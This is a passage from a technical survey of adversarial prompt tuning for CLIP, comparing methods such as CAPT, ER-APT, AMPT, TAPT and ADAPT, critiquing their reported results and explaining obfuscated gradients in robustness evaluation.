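FAP matches the best earlier prompt in much less time, but it does not match the best earlier defence. Its baseline is the learned visual prompt that Mao and colleagues tested alongside TeCoA, rather than the TeCoA encoder with retrained weights.

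### Guidance from a frozen model

A prompt fitted to a few attacked images can lose some of what CLIP learned in pretraining. KgCoOp dealt with a similar problem on clean images by keeping the learned prompt close to a hand-written one. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to predictions on attacked images. Its method, CAPT, starts from a TeCoA encoder and learns 16 vectors per layer in the first nine layers of each encoder.

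Let q be the prediction that a frozen pre-trained CLIP makes for the clean image. The loss is

$$L_{\text{CAPT}}=-\log p_y+\lambda\big[(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,p)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,q)\big]$$

The prediction for the attacked image should agree both with the tuned model's own clean prediction and with the frozen model's. Yang and colleagues set λ to 100. The weight α decides which of the two predictions counts more, and it changes from image to image:

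$$\alpha=\frac{e^{\ell_q}}{e^{\ell_q}+e^{\ell_p}}$$

ℓ_q and ℓ_p are the cross-entropies of the frozen and tuned models on the clean image. The stated purpose is to rely more on the frozen model when it is more reliable, but the printed formula does the opposite. If the frozen model is badly wrong (a loss of 3) and the tuned model is right (a loss of 0.1), α is 95%, so the training signal comes almost entirely from the frozen model's wrong prediction. The formula may only be missing two minus signs, but this is worth checking before reimplementing CAPT.

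Yang and colleagues report the following results on ImageNet, again with clean accuracy before robustness. The last column uses 100 images per class.

| Budget and method | 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots | 100 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255, APT, unified context | 54.6 / 37.9 | 56.4 / 39.8 | 58.0 / 40.8 | 58.6 / 41.5 |
| 1/255, CAPT | 55.4 / 29.9 | 60.7 / 34.2 | 64.3 / 38.9 | 68.8 / 43.1 |
| 4/255, APT, unified context | 37.9 / 11.2 | 39.5 / 11.5 | 40.8 / 12.2 | 41.6 / 12.5 |
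| 4/255, CAPT | 46.8 / 15.3 | 55.9 / 16.7 | 61.0 / 21.7 | 65.7 / 24.5 |

The headline improvements of about 17 points in accuracy and 7.5 in robustness match the results at 4/255. At 1/255, CAPT is less robust than APT until it has 100 images per class. With one image per class, its robustness is almost 9 points below the hand-written prompt's 38.5%.

CAPT's results at 4/255 are surprisingly good. With hand-written prompts, this hardened encoder classifies only 39.6% of clean ImageNet images correctly. CAPT raises that to 65.7%, above ordinary CLIP's 62.1%. On the six datasets that Yang and colleagues report in detail, CAPT's average harmonic mean of clean accuracy and robustness at 16 shots works out to about 45, compared with 26 for APT. Yet when Chen and colleagues ran FAP on a TeCoA encoder at the same budget and number of shots, it scored slightly below APT. FAP's design is close to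 CAPT's, except that it has fewer learned vectors and a different weight on the KL term. An independent rerun of CAPT would show whether those differences account for so large a gain.

CAPT's own ablation, on StanfordCars with 16 shots, suggests that its loss mainly protects clean accuracy:

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on attacked images | 44.4 | 36.7 |
| Clean cross-entropy only | 75.0 | 8.5 |
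| Clean cross-entropy, agreement with itself | 73.9 | 33.2 |
| Clean cross-entropy, agreement with the frozen model | 75.7 | 29.4 |
| Full CAPT loss | 76.1 | 35.7 |

Using the full loss instead of cross-entropy on attacked images raises clean accuracy by 32 points and lowers robustness by one point. Yang and colleagues do not give the perturbation budget for this test, and the full method's robustness here matches neither of their main results on this dataset (51.4% at 1/255 and 26.2% at 4/255).

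Distillation is a related approach, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions. The 2024 paper on adversarial prompt distillation introduced a version called APD, which Zhao and colleagues describe as an extension of FAP. Teacher and student both have learned vectors in the two encoders. The distillation is online, meaning the teacher keeps learning while it guides the student, whereas the guiding model in CAPT never changes.

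### Searching for stronger training attacks

A two-step PGD attack used in training follows a single path and may miss more damaging perturbations nearby. *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced ER-APT, which keeps FAP's encoder, learned vectors and budget but starts from nine perturbations of each image. Each round of the attack has five steps.

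1. Move each of the nine perturbations one PGD step uphill.
2. Rank them by the loss they cause and keep the best three.
3. Make three mutated copies by adding random noise of up to a tenth of the budget.
4. Make three crossovers, each a randomly weighted average of two of the best three.
5. Start the next round with these nine.

After the last round, only the best three perturbations train the prompt.

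ER-APT also drops FAP's cosine factor and adjusts the weights of the clean cross-entropy and the KL term every epoch, giving more weight to the term that is falling more slowly. For example, if the clean loss falls to 80% of its value in the previous epoch while the KL term stays the same, the clean weight moves from its starting value of 1.0 to 0.90, and the KL weight moves from 1.5 to 1.65.

With 16 shots, ER-APT is on average 1.3 points more accurate than FAP on clean images and 1.6 points more robust. Its robustness lead grows to 3.8 points when both methods train and test on half of each dataset's classes. Training takes 1.4 to 1.7 times as long. Removing the evolutionary search reduces performance more than keeping the weights fixed, but this does not show that mutation and crossover help, because ER-APT takes the same number of steps as FAP from nine starting points and so computes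 many more gradients. Ordinary PGD with nine random starts would be a fairer comparison.

The paper offers a theoretical argument as well. If the loss is low at every perturbation in the population, and changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the loss at any other permitted perturbation is bounded by

$$\gamma+L\eta$$

where γ is the average loss over the population and η is the distance to its nearest member. The evolutionary search is supposed to keep η small. With an ℓ∞ budget, however, the permitted perturbations of a colour image form a cube with 150,528 dimensions. Any two corners of the cube are 2ε apart, so a perturbation can be closer than ε to one corner at most. The clean image is already exactly ε from every corner. Nine perturbations thus cover the cube no better than the clean image does by itself, and the argument gives no reason to expect more robustness from this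 method than from ordinary PGD.

The paper lists APT with an average robustness of only 6.4%. Its APT scores are identical, on every dataset, to those that Zhou and colleagues measured for text vectors on ordinary CLIP, so they show APT without the robust encoder it needs. Ghiasvand and colleagues took their APT scores from this paper, so their comparison with AdvCLIP-LoRA probably has the same flaw.

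The other problem is with the AutoAttack results, where ER-APT reportedly beats FAP by 3.3 points. FAP's ImageNet robustness is listed as 41.9% under AutoAttack but 22.9% under PGD, although AutoAttack should be at least as strong an attack. On Caltech101 the order reverses, with 24.5% under AutoAttack and 67.3% under PGD. Some of these values may belong to other datasets, so the claimed lead can't be used as evidence.

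### Mixing several prompts

Zhao and colleagues developed AMPT (adversarial mixture prompt tuning) as a compromise between unified and class-specific contexts. It learns several shared contexts and mixes them differently for each image. It uses eight contexts of 16 vectors on most datasets, but only three contexts on ImageNet, SUN397 and StanfordCars, because eight would take too much computation.

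If t_j^k is the prompt for class j with the k-th context, the vector for class j becomes

$$w_j(f)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k(f)\,g(t_j^k)$$

A small two-layer network, called the router, takes the image's vector f and produces the weights a_k, which add up to one. The contexts and the router are trained together on attacked images, using APT's cross-entropy loss. In both training and testing, the attacker knows the contexts and the router and can try to influence the weights.

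Excluding the router, eight shared contexts have 65,536 learned parameters, less than a tenth of what class-specific contexts need for 100 classes. The table shows average results at 4/255 after training on all the data, except on ImageNet, where training used 100 shots.

| Context | Clean accuracy | Robustness to PGD | Robustness to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unified context | 54.9 | 24.8 | 19.6 |
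| Mixture of unified contexts | 56.6 | 25.9 | 21.2 |
| One class-specific context per class | 59.4 | 27.1 | 22.5 |
| Mixture of class-specific contexts | 58.4 | 27.3 | 22.7 |

The PGD figure for one unified context is Li and colleagues' average. Zhao and colleagues report a higher figure, 23.7%, which includes the EuroSAT score that is almost certainly a mistake. Using their figure reduces the mixture's gain under PGD from 2.2 points to 1.1. The mixture closes roughly half of the gap between shared and class-specific contexts. Giving each class several contexts of its own barely improves robustness and lowers clean accuracy by a point, which fits the earlier observation that even a one-vector class-specific context is flexible enough.

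With 16 shots, the mixture of unified contexts is only 0.7 points more accurate under PGD than a single unified context. It is about as robust as class-specific contexts (20.9% compared with 20.7%) but 2.4 points less accurate on clean images. Its main advantage is that it still accepts new class names.

In a 16-shot ablation on Caltech101, robustness rose from 56.8% with one context to 59.6% with three and 60.1% with eight. Averaging the eight contexts without the router gave 59.2%, so most of the gain comes from having several contexts. Zhao and colleagues say that these tests used class-specific contexts, but the single-context scores exactly match those of the unified context in their main results. Yang and colleagues list 57.3% for a single class-specific context on this dataset. With that baseline, the gain from using eight contexts would be 2.8 points instead of 3.4.

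AMPT's router gives each image its own class vectors, but the geometric limit on text prompts still applies because the router's only input is the image's vector. If an attacker can move images of a cat and a dog to the same vector, the router produces the same weights for both, and the model gives both the same answer. AMPT can draw more complicated boundaries than APT, but it still needs an encoder that keeps the classes apart under attack.

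### Adjusting the prompt to each test image

All the methods so far finish training before the model is tested. *TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tunes the prompt again for every image it classifies, without knowing the image's label. The starting prompt comes from adversarial prompt tuning on ImageNet and has learned vectors in one or both encoders of an ordinary CLIP. For each new image, TAPT does the following:

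1. Make 63 altered copies by random cropping and flipping, and add the original.
2. Classify all 64 and keep the tenth with the most confident predictions.
3. Compute a loss from these copies that needs no label.
4. Change the prompt by one gradient step and use it to classify the image.
5. Restore the starting prompt before the next image.

The loss is

$$L_{\text{TAPT}}=H(\bar p)+\alpha D_{\text{adv}}+(1-\alpha)D_{\text{clean}}$$

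The first term is the entropy of the average prediction over the selected copies. It is low when the copies agree on a confident answer. The other terms compare the means and variances of the image's internal vectors, layer by layer, with values stored from ImageNet. Wang and colleagues computed two sets of these stored values, one with an adversarially trained prompt and one with a prompt trained on clean images, and gave them equal weight.

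Lowering the entropy strengthens whichever answer is ahead. If the copies of a cat image give cat an average probability of 60% and dog 40%, the step raises the probability of cat, but if an attack has reversed these numbers, it raises the probability of dog. The entropy term can therefore help correct the prediction for an attacked image only if cropping and flipping have already weakened the attack, or if the alignment terms move the image vector far enough back.

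Cropping may well account for much of TAPT's robustness. In the AdvPT experiments, random resizing alone removed much of the PGD attack's effect, though the attacker had not accounted for resizing. Averaging the predictions for TAPT's 64 copies of an image without tuning the prompt would show how much the tuning adds.

The reported gains are very large. The table shows average robustness over 11 datasets under AutoAttack at 1/255, when the two encoders have separate learned vectors. It also includes the main scores of TAME, which builds on TAPT.

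| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP, hand-written prompts | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prompt tuned on ImageNet, then fixed | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| TAPT | 53.8 | 49.0 |
| TAME | 54.1 | 49.1 |

In this version, TAPT also raises average clean accuracy with the ViT-B/16 by 10.4 points over the fixed prompt. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's weights but computes the perturbation before inference, so apparently before TAPT adjusts the prompt. The gains may not hold against an attacker who anticipates the adjustment.

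One step provides most of the benefit, and more steps help on some datasets, such as ImageNet and DTD. With vectors in both encoders, a single step adds about 0.17 seconds per image. That makes TAPT roughly a hundred times slower than APT was in Chen and colleagues' measurements, though those used different hardware.

Restoring the prompt after every image is also important. Wang and colleagues tried letting the changes accumulate:

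| Prompt restored after | Robustness on ImageNet | Average robustness on ten other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Every image | 49.9 | 47.9 |
| 8 images | 51.1 | 47.5 |
| 32 images | 51.6 | 44.5 |
| Never | 0.5 | 3.8 |

On ImageNet, keeping changes to the prompt for up to 32 images helped slightly. Never restoring the prompt made the defence collapse, probably because each step reinforces the model's current answers, including the wrong ones. Accumulated changes would also let an attacker submit images designed to spoil the prompt for later users. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend restoring the prompt after every image.

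In *TAME*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that one adjustable prompt cannot handle the variety of possible attacks. TAME keeps a bank of learned prompts, called experts, and a router mixes them for each image, much as in AMPT. It adds two terms to TAPT's loss, one to encourage the router to use all the experts and one to keep the experts different from one another. As with TAPT, the attacker computes the perturbation before inference.

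Wang and colleagues report that TAME consistently beats TAPT, but its main scores are only 0.3 and 0.1 points higher than those in the original TAPT experiments. If the two sets of experiments are comparable, nearly all of the robustness comes from adjusting the prompt at test time, and the bank of experts adds very little.

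## Does the robustness carry over to new classes and new data?

A unified context accepts any class name, so a user can learn it on one set of classes and apply it to another. Li and colleagues found that an APT prompt learned on ImageNet made CLIP slightly more robust on other datasets. But in August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that prompts learned on half of a dataset's classes left CLIP less robust on the other half than hand-written prompts did.

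### Prompts learned on ImageNet

Li and colleagues learned a single context vector from 100 ImageNet images per class at a budget of 4/255, then put it in front of the class names of ten other datasets. Robustness averaged 12.1%, compared with 10.4% for the same encoder with what appears to be one general template and 10.3% with templates written for each dataset. Clean accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 32.3% for the dataset-specific templates.

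More than 40% of the gain over the general template came from OxfordPets, where robustness rose from 14.6% to 21.9%. ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, so many of the OxfordPets classes were not really new. On the other datasets, average robustness rose from 9.9% to 11.1%. Compared with the dataset-specific templates, the learned vector lowered clean accuracy on four datasets but did not lower robustness on any.

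Li and colleagues also tested new kinds of images of the same classes, after learning four context vectors from 16 images per class. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robustness.

| Test images | Hand-written prompt | Linear head | APT, unified context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 39.9 / 10.3 | 31.9 / 12.9 | 40.8 / 12.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | 32.7 / 7.5 | 25.6 / 9.5 | 33.2 / 9.0 |
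| ImageNet-Sketch | 17.4 / 7.2 | 10.0 / 5.1 | 18.4 / 8.0 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons) | 21.5 / 5.8 | 13.3 / 4.6 | 22.7 / 7.0 |
| ObjectNet (unusual positions) | 9.2 / 1.2 | 5.6 / 0.9 | 9.3 / 1.5 |

APT beats the hand-written prompt in every row, whereas the class-specific context fell below that prompt throughout. The linear head is the most robust method on ordinary photographs, but it has no class names to rely on when the images change, and it falls below the hand-written prompt on the other three collections.

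Chen and colleagues repeated this test with 16 context vectors and ImageNet-A in place of ObjectNet. APT raised average robustness on the four collections from 6.9% to 7.7% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

CAPT scores much higher on shifted images, as it does on ImageNet itself. When Yang and colleagues removed the guidance from a frozen CLIP, robustness fell by 3.3 points on ImageNet and 3.0 on ImageNet-V2, but by only 1.0 on ImageNet-R and 0.4 on sketches, the two sets that differ most from the training photographs.

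### Prompts learned on half of the classes

The base-to-new test that exposed CoOp's overfitting on clean images can also be run on attacked images. Zhou and colleagues, who developed FAP, did this in 2024 with an ordinary ViT-B/32 CLIP and an attack budget of 1/255. After training on 16 images per base class, FAP had 38.1% robustness on the base classes and 21.9% on the new ones. ER-APT later reached 41.8% and 26.3%, according to *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models*. Hand-written prompts on ordinary CLIP keep only about 4% at this budget, so some of the protection from vectors inside the image encoder carries over to new classes.

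Chen and colleagues ran the test with a TeCoA encoder at 4/255, again with 16 images per base class. APT raised average robustness on the base classes from 14.6% to 27.4%, but on the new classes it lowered robustness from 16.14% to 10.96% and clean accuracy from 42.2% to 30.1%.

On new classes, APT had lower clean accuracy than the hand-written prompts on all 11 datasets and lower robustness on nine. The exceptions were StanfordCars and FGVCAircraft, where neither prompt's robustness exceeded about 3%. The worst case was EuroSAT, where APT classified 12.0% of clean images correctly, compared with about 20% expected from random guessing among the five new classes.

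### Loss curves and the shortcut explanation

Chen and colleagues tracked the loss on Caltech101 during APT training. The loss on attacked test images fell or stayed level for the base classes but rose for the new classes. The gap between the losses on attacked and clean images stayed roughly constant for the base classes but kept growing for the new ones.

They call this pattern robust generalisation overfitting, which is distinct from robust overfitting, where a model gets worse on attacked test images of the same classes it trains on. The difference between base and new classes appeared at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.004 and with 50 to 200 epochs of training, although its size varied.

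Their explanation is that the prompt learns to recognise the patterns that PGD produces on images of the base classes. This shortcut lowers the training loss but does not help with other classes. They call these patterns pseudo-robust features.

The accuracy figures suggest that APT's learned prompt is less robust than the hand-written prompts on new classes mainly because it classifies fewer clean images correctly. Under attack, about 38% of the hand-written prompts' correct answers stay correct, compared with about 36% of APT's. If APT had also kept 38%, its lower clean accuracy alone would have reduced robustness to about 11.5%, which accounts for nearly nine tenths of the drop.

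The growing loss gap does not contradict this. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a prompt that makes CLIP more confident also increases the loss from each wrong answer. The loss on attacked images can then keep rising even if the number of wrong answers hardly changes.

Attacks may still make ordinary overfitting worse. *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge* (2025) reports 66.6% for CoOp on new classes without attacks, about a tenth below the 74.2% of hand-written prompts. APT's clean accuracy is more than a quarter below that of hand-written prompts. But the encoders and training schedules differ, and Chen and colleagues do not report a control prompt trained on clean images with the same TeCoA encoder.

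They looked for shortcuts in CLIP's image vectors on DTD, a dataset of textures. They kept the hand-written prompt fixed and trained a matrix on attacked images of the base classes to extract the useful part of each image vector. They then subtracted that part to get the remainder. The first row below comes from their main experiment, which used the same encoder and dataset.

| Part of the image vector | Base: clean / robustness | New: clean / robustness |
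|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 32.9 / 16.1 | 34.3 / 18.5 |
| Part extracted for base classes | 37.3 / 15.7 | 22.5 / 10.7 |
| Remainder | 19.9 / 9.8 | 30.6 / 15.0 |

The remainder works better on new classes than the extracted part does, which Chen and colleagues take as support for their account. But removing the extracted part from the whole vector lowers robustness on new classes by 3.5 points. Removing a pure shortcut should not hurt performance there, so the extracted part evidently contains information that is useful for new classes.

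### Why the two findings differ

The prompts that transferred well came from ImageNet, which has far more classes than the other datasets. Zhao and colleagues instead learned an APT prompt on all the training images of Caltech101 and tested it on nine other datasets. The table compares their result with those of Li and colleagues (first row) and Chen and colleagues (the other rows), all at 4/255. The average for hand-written prompts in the Caltech101 row comes from Zhao and colleagues' results for individual datasets.

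| Prompt learned on | Classes | Images | Context vectors | Tested on | Hand-written: clean / robustness | APT: clean / robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 | Ten other datasets | 32.3 / 10.3 | 32.5 / 12.1 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 16,000 | 16 | Ten other datasets | 33.0 / 10.9 | 31.4 / 11.7 |
| Half of ImageNet | 500 | 8,000 | 16 | The other half | 45.0 / 13.7 | 38.6 / 12.5 |
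| Caltech101 | 100 | about 4,100 | 16 | Nine other datasets | 27.4 / 6.7 | 14.8 / 3.4 |
| Half of each of ten datasets | 5 to 199 | 80 to about 3,200 | 16 | The other half | 41.9 / 16.4 | 29.3 / 10.8 |

The prompt trained on Caltech101 halves both clean accuracy and robustness on other datasets, so the change of dataset alone does not explain the good results of the prompt trained on ImageNet. A context that has to work for 1,000 varied class names can adapt less to any particular group of them.

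The number of training classes only partly explains how well robustness carries over to new classes. In the base-to-new test, APT keeps 91% of the hand-written prompts' robustness on the new classes of ImageNet, which has the most classes, and 24% on those of EuroSAT, which has the fewest. But it keeps 79% on OxfordPets after training on 19 classes and only 64% on SUN397 after training on 199. The results probably also depend on how closely the new classes resemble the old ones and, for ImageNet, on APT's shorter training.

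Context length may also affect how well the prompts transfer. The 16-vector ImageNet prompt loses 1.6 points of clean accuracy on other datasets, while the one-vector prompt loses none. However, the one-vector prompt also had six times as many training images, so the effects of context length and training data are hard to separate. With 16 training images per class, prompts with 4 and 16 vectors gained about the same robustness on shifted versions of ImageNet. A base-to-new test at several context lengths would show whether length matters, but neither group reports one.

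The loss on new classes has a special cause in ImageNet's case, because TeCoA had already trained the encoder on those classes with a hand-written template, while the learned prompt had not seen them.

### How ADAPT trains its prompt

Chen and colleagues designed ADAPT to keep shortcuts out of the prompt. It trains a target prompt alongside a small pool of decoy prompts, which the user discards after training. Each prompt is an ordinary unified context of 16 vectors.

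1. Attack a batch of images with three PGD steps, using the target prompt.
2. Pick one of the two decoy prompts at random.
3. Update the decoy to classify the attacked images correctly while moving away from the hand-written prompt.
4. Update the target to classify the same images correctly while staying near the hand-written prompt and at right angles to the decoy.

Let u, d and w be the class vectors of the target, decoy and hand-written prompts. With x̃ for the attacked image and L for the cross-entropy, the two losses are

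$$L_{\text{decoy}}=L(\tilde x,d,y)+\alpha\cos(d,w)$$

$$L_{\text{target}}=L(\tilde x,u,y)+\beta\,\|u-w\|_1+\lambda\cos^2(\bar u,\bar d)$$

The bars denote averages over all classes. The method thus combines cross-entropy with three other terms:

- The dissimilarity loss, α cos(d, w), pushes the decoy away from the hand-written prompt, with α = 0.01.
- The semantic loss, β‖u − w‖₁, adds up the differences between the target's vectors and the hand-written ones, with β = 30. KgCoOp uses almost the same penalty for clean images.
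- The orthogonal loss, λ cos²(ū, d̄), is zero when the target's average vector is at right angles to the decoy's, with λ = 0.05.

The decoy learns five times as fast as the target so that it picks up the shortcuts quickly. The orthogonal loss updates only the target.

A toy example with two features shows the intended effect. In the training data, birds centre on (1.5, 3) and non-birds on (−1.5, −3). The first feature represents meaning. The second is a shortcut that separates the classes twice as widely. The shortcut reverses in the test data, so birds centre on (1.5, −3). The table gives the margin for a bird at the centre of its class, which is positive if the classifier is right.

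| Direction used by the classifier | Margin in training | Margin after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Through both centres: (0.45, 0.89) | 3.35 | −2.01 |
| Meaning only: (1, 0) | 1.50 | 1.50 |

In Chen and colleagues' simulation, ordinary adversarial training learns the shortcut and has no robustness on the test data. ADAPT's decoy learns the shortcut and forces the target towards the semantic direction.

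The first classifier fails completely only because the shortcut reverses. If the shortcut disappeared instead, birds would centre on (1.5, 0), and the classifier would still be right, with a margin of 0.67. The example also keeps the same two classes, whereas CLIP computes a new vector for each new class name, so the example is closer to a change in the images than to a change of classes.

The orthogonal loss also has a weakness that the toy example hides. The similarity between an image f and class i splits into two parts:

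$$f\cdot u_i=f\cdot\bar u+f\cdot(u_i-\bar u)$$

The first part, the average ū, is the same for every class, so it does not affect the answer. The orthogonal loss constrains only this part of the target, so it does not directly stop the target from using the decoy's shortcuts to tell classes apart. It could help indirectly, because changing a shared context usually changes the differences between classes as well.

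### What the theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about new classes. They assume that every image vector f, attacked or not, has length 1 and is the sum of a semantic part s and a perpendicular shortcut part r of length at most B. They also assume that the hand-written vectors contain no shortcut part and classify s correctly by a margin of at least γ for all but a fraction ζ of new images.

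Let a be the largest distance between a target vector and the hand-written vector for the same class, and b the length of the largest shortcut part in any target vector. The theorem states that if

$$\gamma>2a+2Bb$$

then the target prompt's error rate on new classes is at most ζ, however the shortcut part changes. The semantic loss is meant to keep a small, and the orthogonal loss to keep b small.

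The same assumptions give a stronger result without b. For the correct class y and any other class c,

$$f\cdot(u_y-u_c)=f\cdot(w_y-w_c)+f\cdot\big[(u_y-w_y)-(u_c-w_c)\big]\ge\gamma-2a$$

The first term is at least γ because the hand-written vectors are insensitive to r. The second cannot fall below −2a because f has length 1. So γ > 2a is enough for the guarantee, which needs neither the decoys nor the orthogonal loss.

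The condition is also very strict. In the cat example, the margin between "cat" and "dog" was 0.03, so every target vector would have to stay within 0.015 of its hand-written counterpart, an angle of less than one degree, which leaves almost no room for learning. The hand-written prompts themselves satisfy the condition, and the theorem covers only images that they already classify correctly, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement over them.

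### Results at both budgets

The table shows Chen and colleagues' averages over the 11 datasets, with clean accuracy listed before robustness. All the methods start from TeCoA encoders. The last version of ADAPT also has learned vectors inside both encoders, as FAP does.

| Method | 4/255, base | 4/255, new | 1/255, base | 1/255, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 44.5 / 14.6 | 42.2 / 16.1 | 54.4 / 40.1 | 55.6 / 41.6 |
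| APT | 58.6 / 27.4 | 30.1 / 11.0 | 71.5 / 55.3 | 44.0 / 31.7 |
| ADAPT | 60.0 / 27.5 | 39.0 / 15.7 | 72.8 / 57.9 | 51.0 / 38.0 |
| FAP | 58.0 / 28.0 | 39.8 / 16.2 | 72.4 / 57.3 | 56.6 / 43.3 |
| ADAPT, vectors in both encoders | 56.8 / 28.5 | 41.4 / 17.8 | 72.2 / 56.6 | 61.2 / 45.9 |

At 4/255, ADAPT recovers most of what APT loses on new classes without losing anything on the base classes. Its robustness on new classes is 15.65%, still just below the 16.14% of hand-written prompts, and its clean accuracy is 3 points lower than theirs. About two fifths of the average gain over APT comes from EuroSAT, where robustness rises from 5.3% to 26.6%. ADAPT is also between APT and the hand-written prompts under AutoAttack.

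At 1/255, text-only ADAPT is 6.4 points more robust than APT on new classes but 3.6 points less robust than hand-written prompts. Only the methods with vectors inside the image encoder are more robust than hand-written prompts on new classes. FAP matches hand-written prompts at 4/255 and beats them by 1.7 points at 1/255. ADAPT with vectors in both encoders beats them by 1.6 points at 4/255 and 4.3 points at 1/255, where it also has higher clean accuracy. The pattern is similar with a TeCoA ViT-L/14 and with a FARE encoder at 4/255, where text-only ADAPT is again slightly less robust than hand-written prompts and ADAPT with vectors in both encoders is more robust.

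Using APT's prompt for the base classes and a hand-written prompt for the new ones does better than text-only ADAPT. This is possible because the test handles base and new classes separately. Chen and colleagues summarise each method by the harmonic mean of its four scores, and by that measure the combination would score 28.7 at 4/255, against 28.1 for ADAPT and 28.6 for FAP. At 1/255, it would score 54.0, above ADAPT's 52.0 but below FAP's 55.5. ADAPT would be more clearly useful if base and new classes appeared in the same list of possible answers, but Chen and colleagues do not test that case under attack.

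ADAPT also adds little robustness when the prompt is tuned on ImageNet. On the ten other datasets, its robustness is 11.72%, compared with 11.70% for APT. But it recovers about 1 of the 1.6 points of clean accuracy that APT loses on those datasets.

*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher score on new classes. Its method, CLBP, uses the vectors of a hand-written prompt to generate extra inputs for the image encoder, then adjusts the text prompt to the resulting image vector. At 1/255, CLBP reaches 62.5% clean accuracy and 54.9% robustness on new classes, against 49.6% and 21.9% for FAP on ordinary CLIP.

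Unlike FAP, CLBP also combines its predictions for 32 randomly altered copies of each image. On Caltech101, a version with neither the hand-written starting point nor the two adjustments had 84.5% robustness, compared with 92.0% for the full method, so the copies probably provide much of the protection. Adding the hand-written starting point to a version with both adjustments raised robustness from 75.4% to 91.2% on Caltech101 but only from 55.7% to 56.7% on DTD. Liu and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on new classes.

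### The hand-written prompt or the decoys?

Chen and colleagues removed parts of ADAPT one at a time and repeated the base-to-new test at 4/255.

| Version | Base: clean / robustness | New: clean / robustness |
|---|---|---|
| APT | 58.6 / 27.4 | 30.1 / 11.0 |
| ADAPT without the semantic loss | 58.3 / 27.4 | 34.1 / 12.5 |
| ADAPT without the orthogonal loss | 60.2 / 27.6 | 37.5 / 13.2 |
| ADAPT without the pool of decoys | 60.0 / 27.6 | 36.4 / 14.8 |
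| ADAPT without the dissimilarity loss | 59.8 / 27.5 | 38.3 / 15.0 |
| Full ADAPT | 60.0 / 27.5 | 39.0 / 15.7 |

Without the orthogonal loss, the decoys cannot affect the target, so that version is APT plus a penalty for moving away from the hand-written prompt. The penalty raises clean accuracy on new classes by 7.4 points and robustness by 2.2. Adding the decoys then raises them by a further 1.5 and 2.5 points. If the decoys are added first, they contribute 4.0 and 1.6 points, and the penalty then adds 4.8 and 3.1. Averaged over the two orders, the penalty accounts for about two thirds of the gain in clean accuracy and a little over half of the gain in robustness.

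The decoys' share is less certain than this calculation suggests. Removing every decoy should have the same effect on the target as removing the orthogonal loss, but the version without the pool is 1.6 points more robust on new classes than the version without the loss. Chen and colleagues may have kept one decoy in the version without the pool, since they also report that two decoys work better than one. If they removed them all, the 1.6 points are random variation between two equivalent runs, and the decoys' contribution of 1.6 to 2.5 points is not much larger. Chen and colleagues give no standard deviations, but Zhou and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 2.6 points for FAP's robustness on new classes in the 2024 base-to-new test.

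Chen and colleagues also plotted the prompts' vectors for Caltech101. The target's vectors lie near the hand-written ones, and the decoys' lie far away. However, the semantic and dissimilarity losses would produce this arrangement whether or not the decoys had learned any shortcuts. Replacing the decoys with fixed random directions would better test whether the shortcuts matter.

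## Can the reported robustness be trusted?

A robustness score is only an upper limit on true robustness, because a better attack might find harmful perturbations that the test missed. Clean accuracy A is another upper limit, because leaving the image unchanged is a permitted perturbation:

$$R_{\text{true}}\le\min(R_{\text{measured}},\,A)$$

The measured score can be far too high, as the TGA-ZSR encoder's collapse under AutoAttack showed.

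### How gradients mislead an attack

PGD needs gradients that point towards a higher loss. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of ten before CLIP processes the image. The values 102, 103 and 104 all become 100, so a tiny change has no effect, the gradient is zero, and PGD never leaves its random starting point. Yet an attacker with a budget of four levels can raise 103 to 107, which the defence rounds to 110. The defence therefore looks robust under PGD even though it can enlarge an attacker's change from four levels to ten.

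Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call such gradients obfuscated and describe three causes. Rounding and similar operations make the gradient wrong or undefined. Random changes to the image make the gradient vary between runs. Very long chains of computation can make it vanish or explode.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference, all reported to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. If a defence uses rounding, for example, the attacker can keep the rounding when computing the model's answer but ignore it when computing the gradient. If a defence makes random changes, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. The adversarial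 training of Mądry and colleagues, on which APT is based, showed no sign of obfuscated gradients.

CLIP's low temperature could cause it by accident. If the correct class leads every other class by 0.2 in cosine similarity, and τ is 0.01, each wrong class has a probability of at most about 0.000000002. Software that stores numbers in 16 bits rounds this to zero, and the gradient of the cross-entropy disappears with it. The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, avoids this by maximising the difference between the scores themselves:

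$$L_{\text{CW}}=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\max_{j\ne y}\cos(w_j,f)-\cos(w_y,f)\Big)$$

The gradient of this loss does not shrink as the model becomes more confident. AutoAttack adds another safeguard because one of its four attacks uses no gradients.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of misleading gradients:

- A single-step attack does more damage than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients does more damage than one with full access.
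- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random search finds harmful perturbations where PGD finds none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

### Attacking the wrong model

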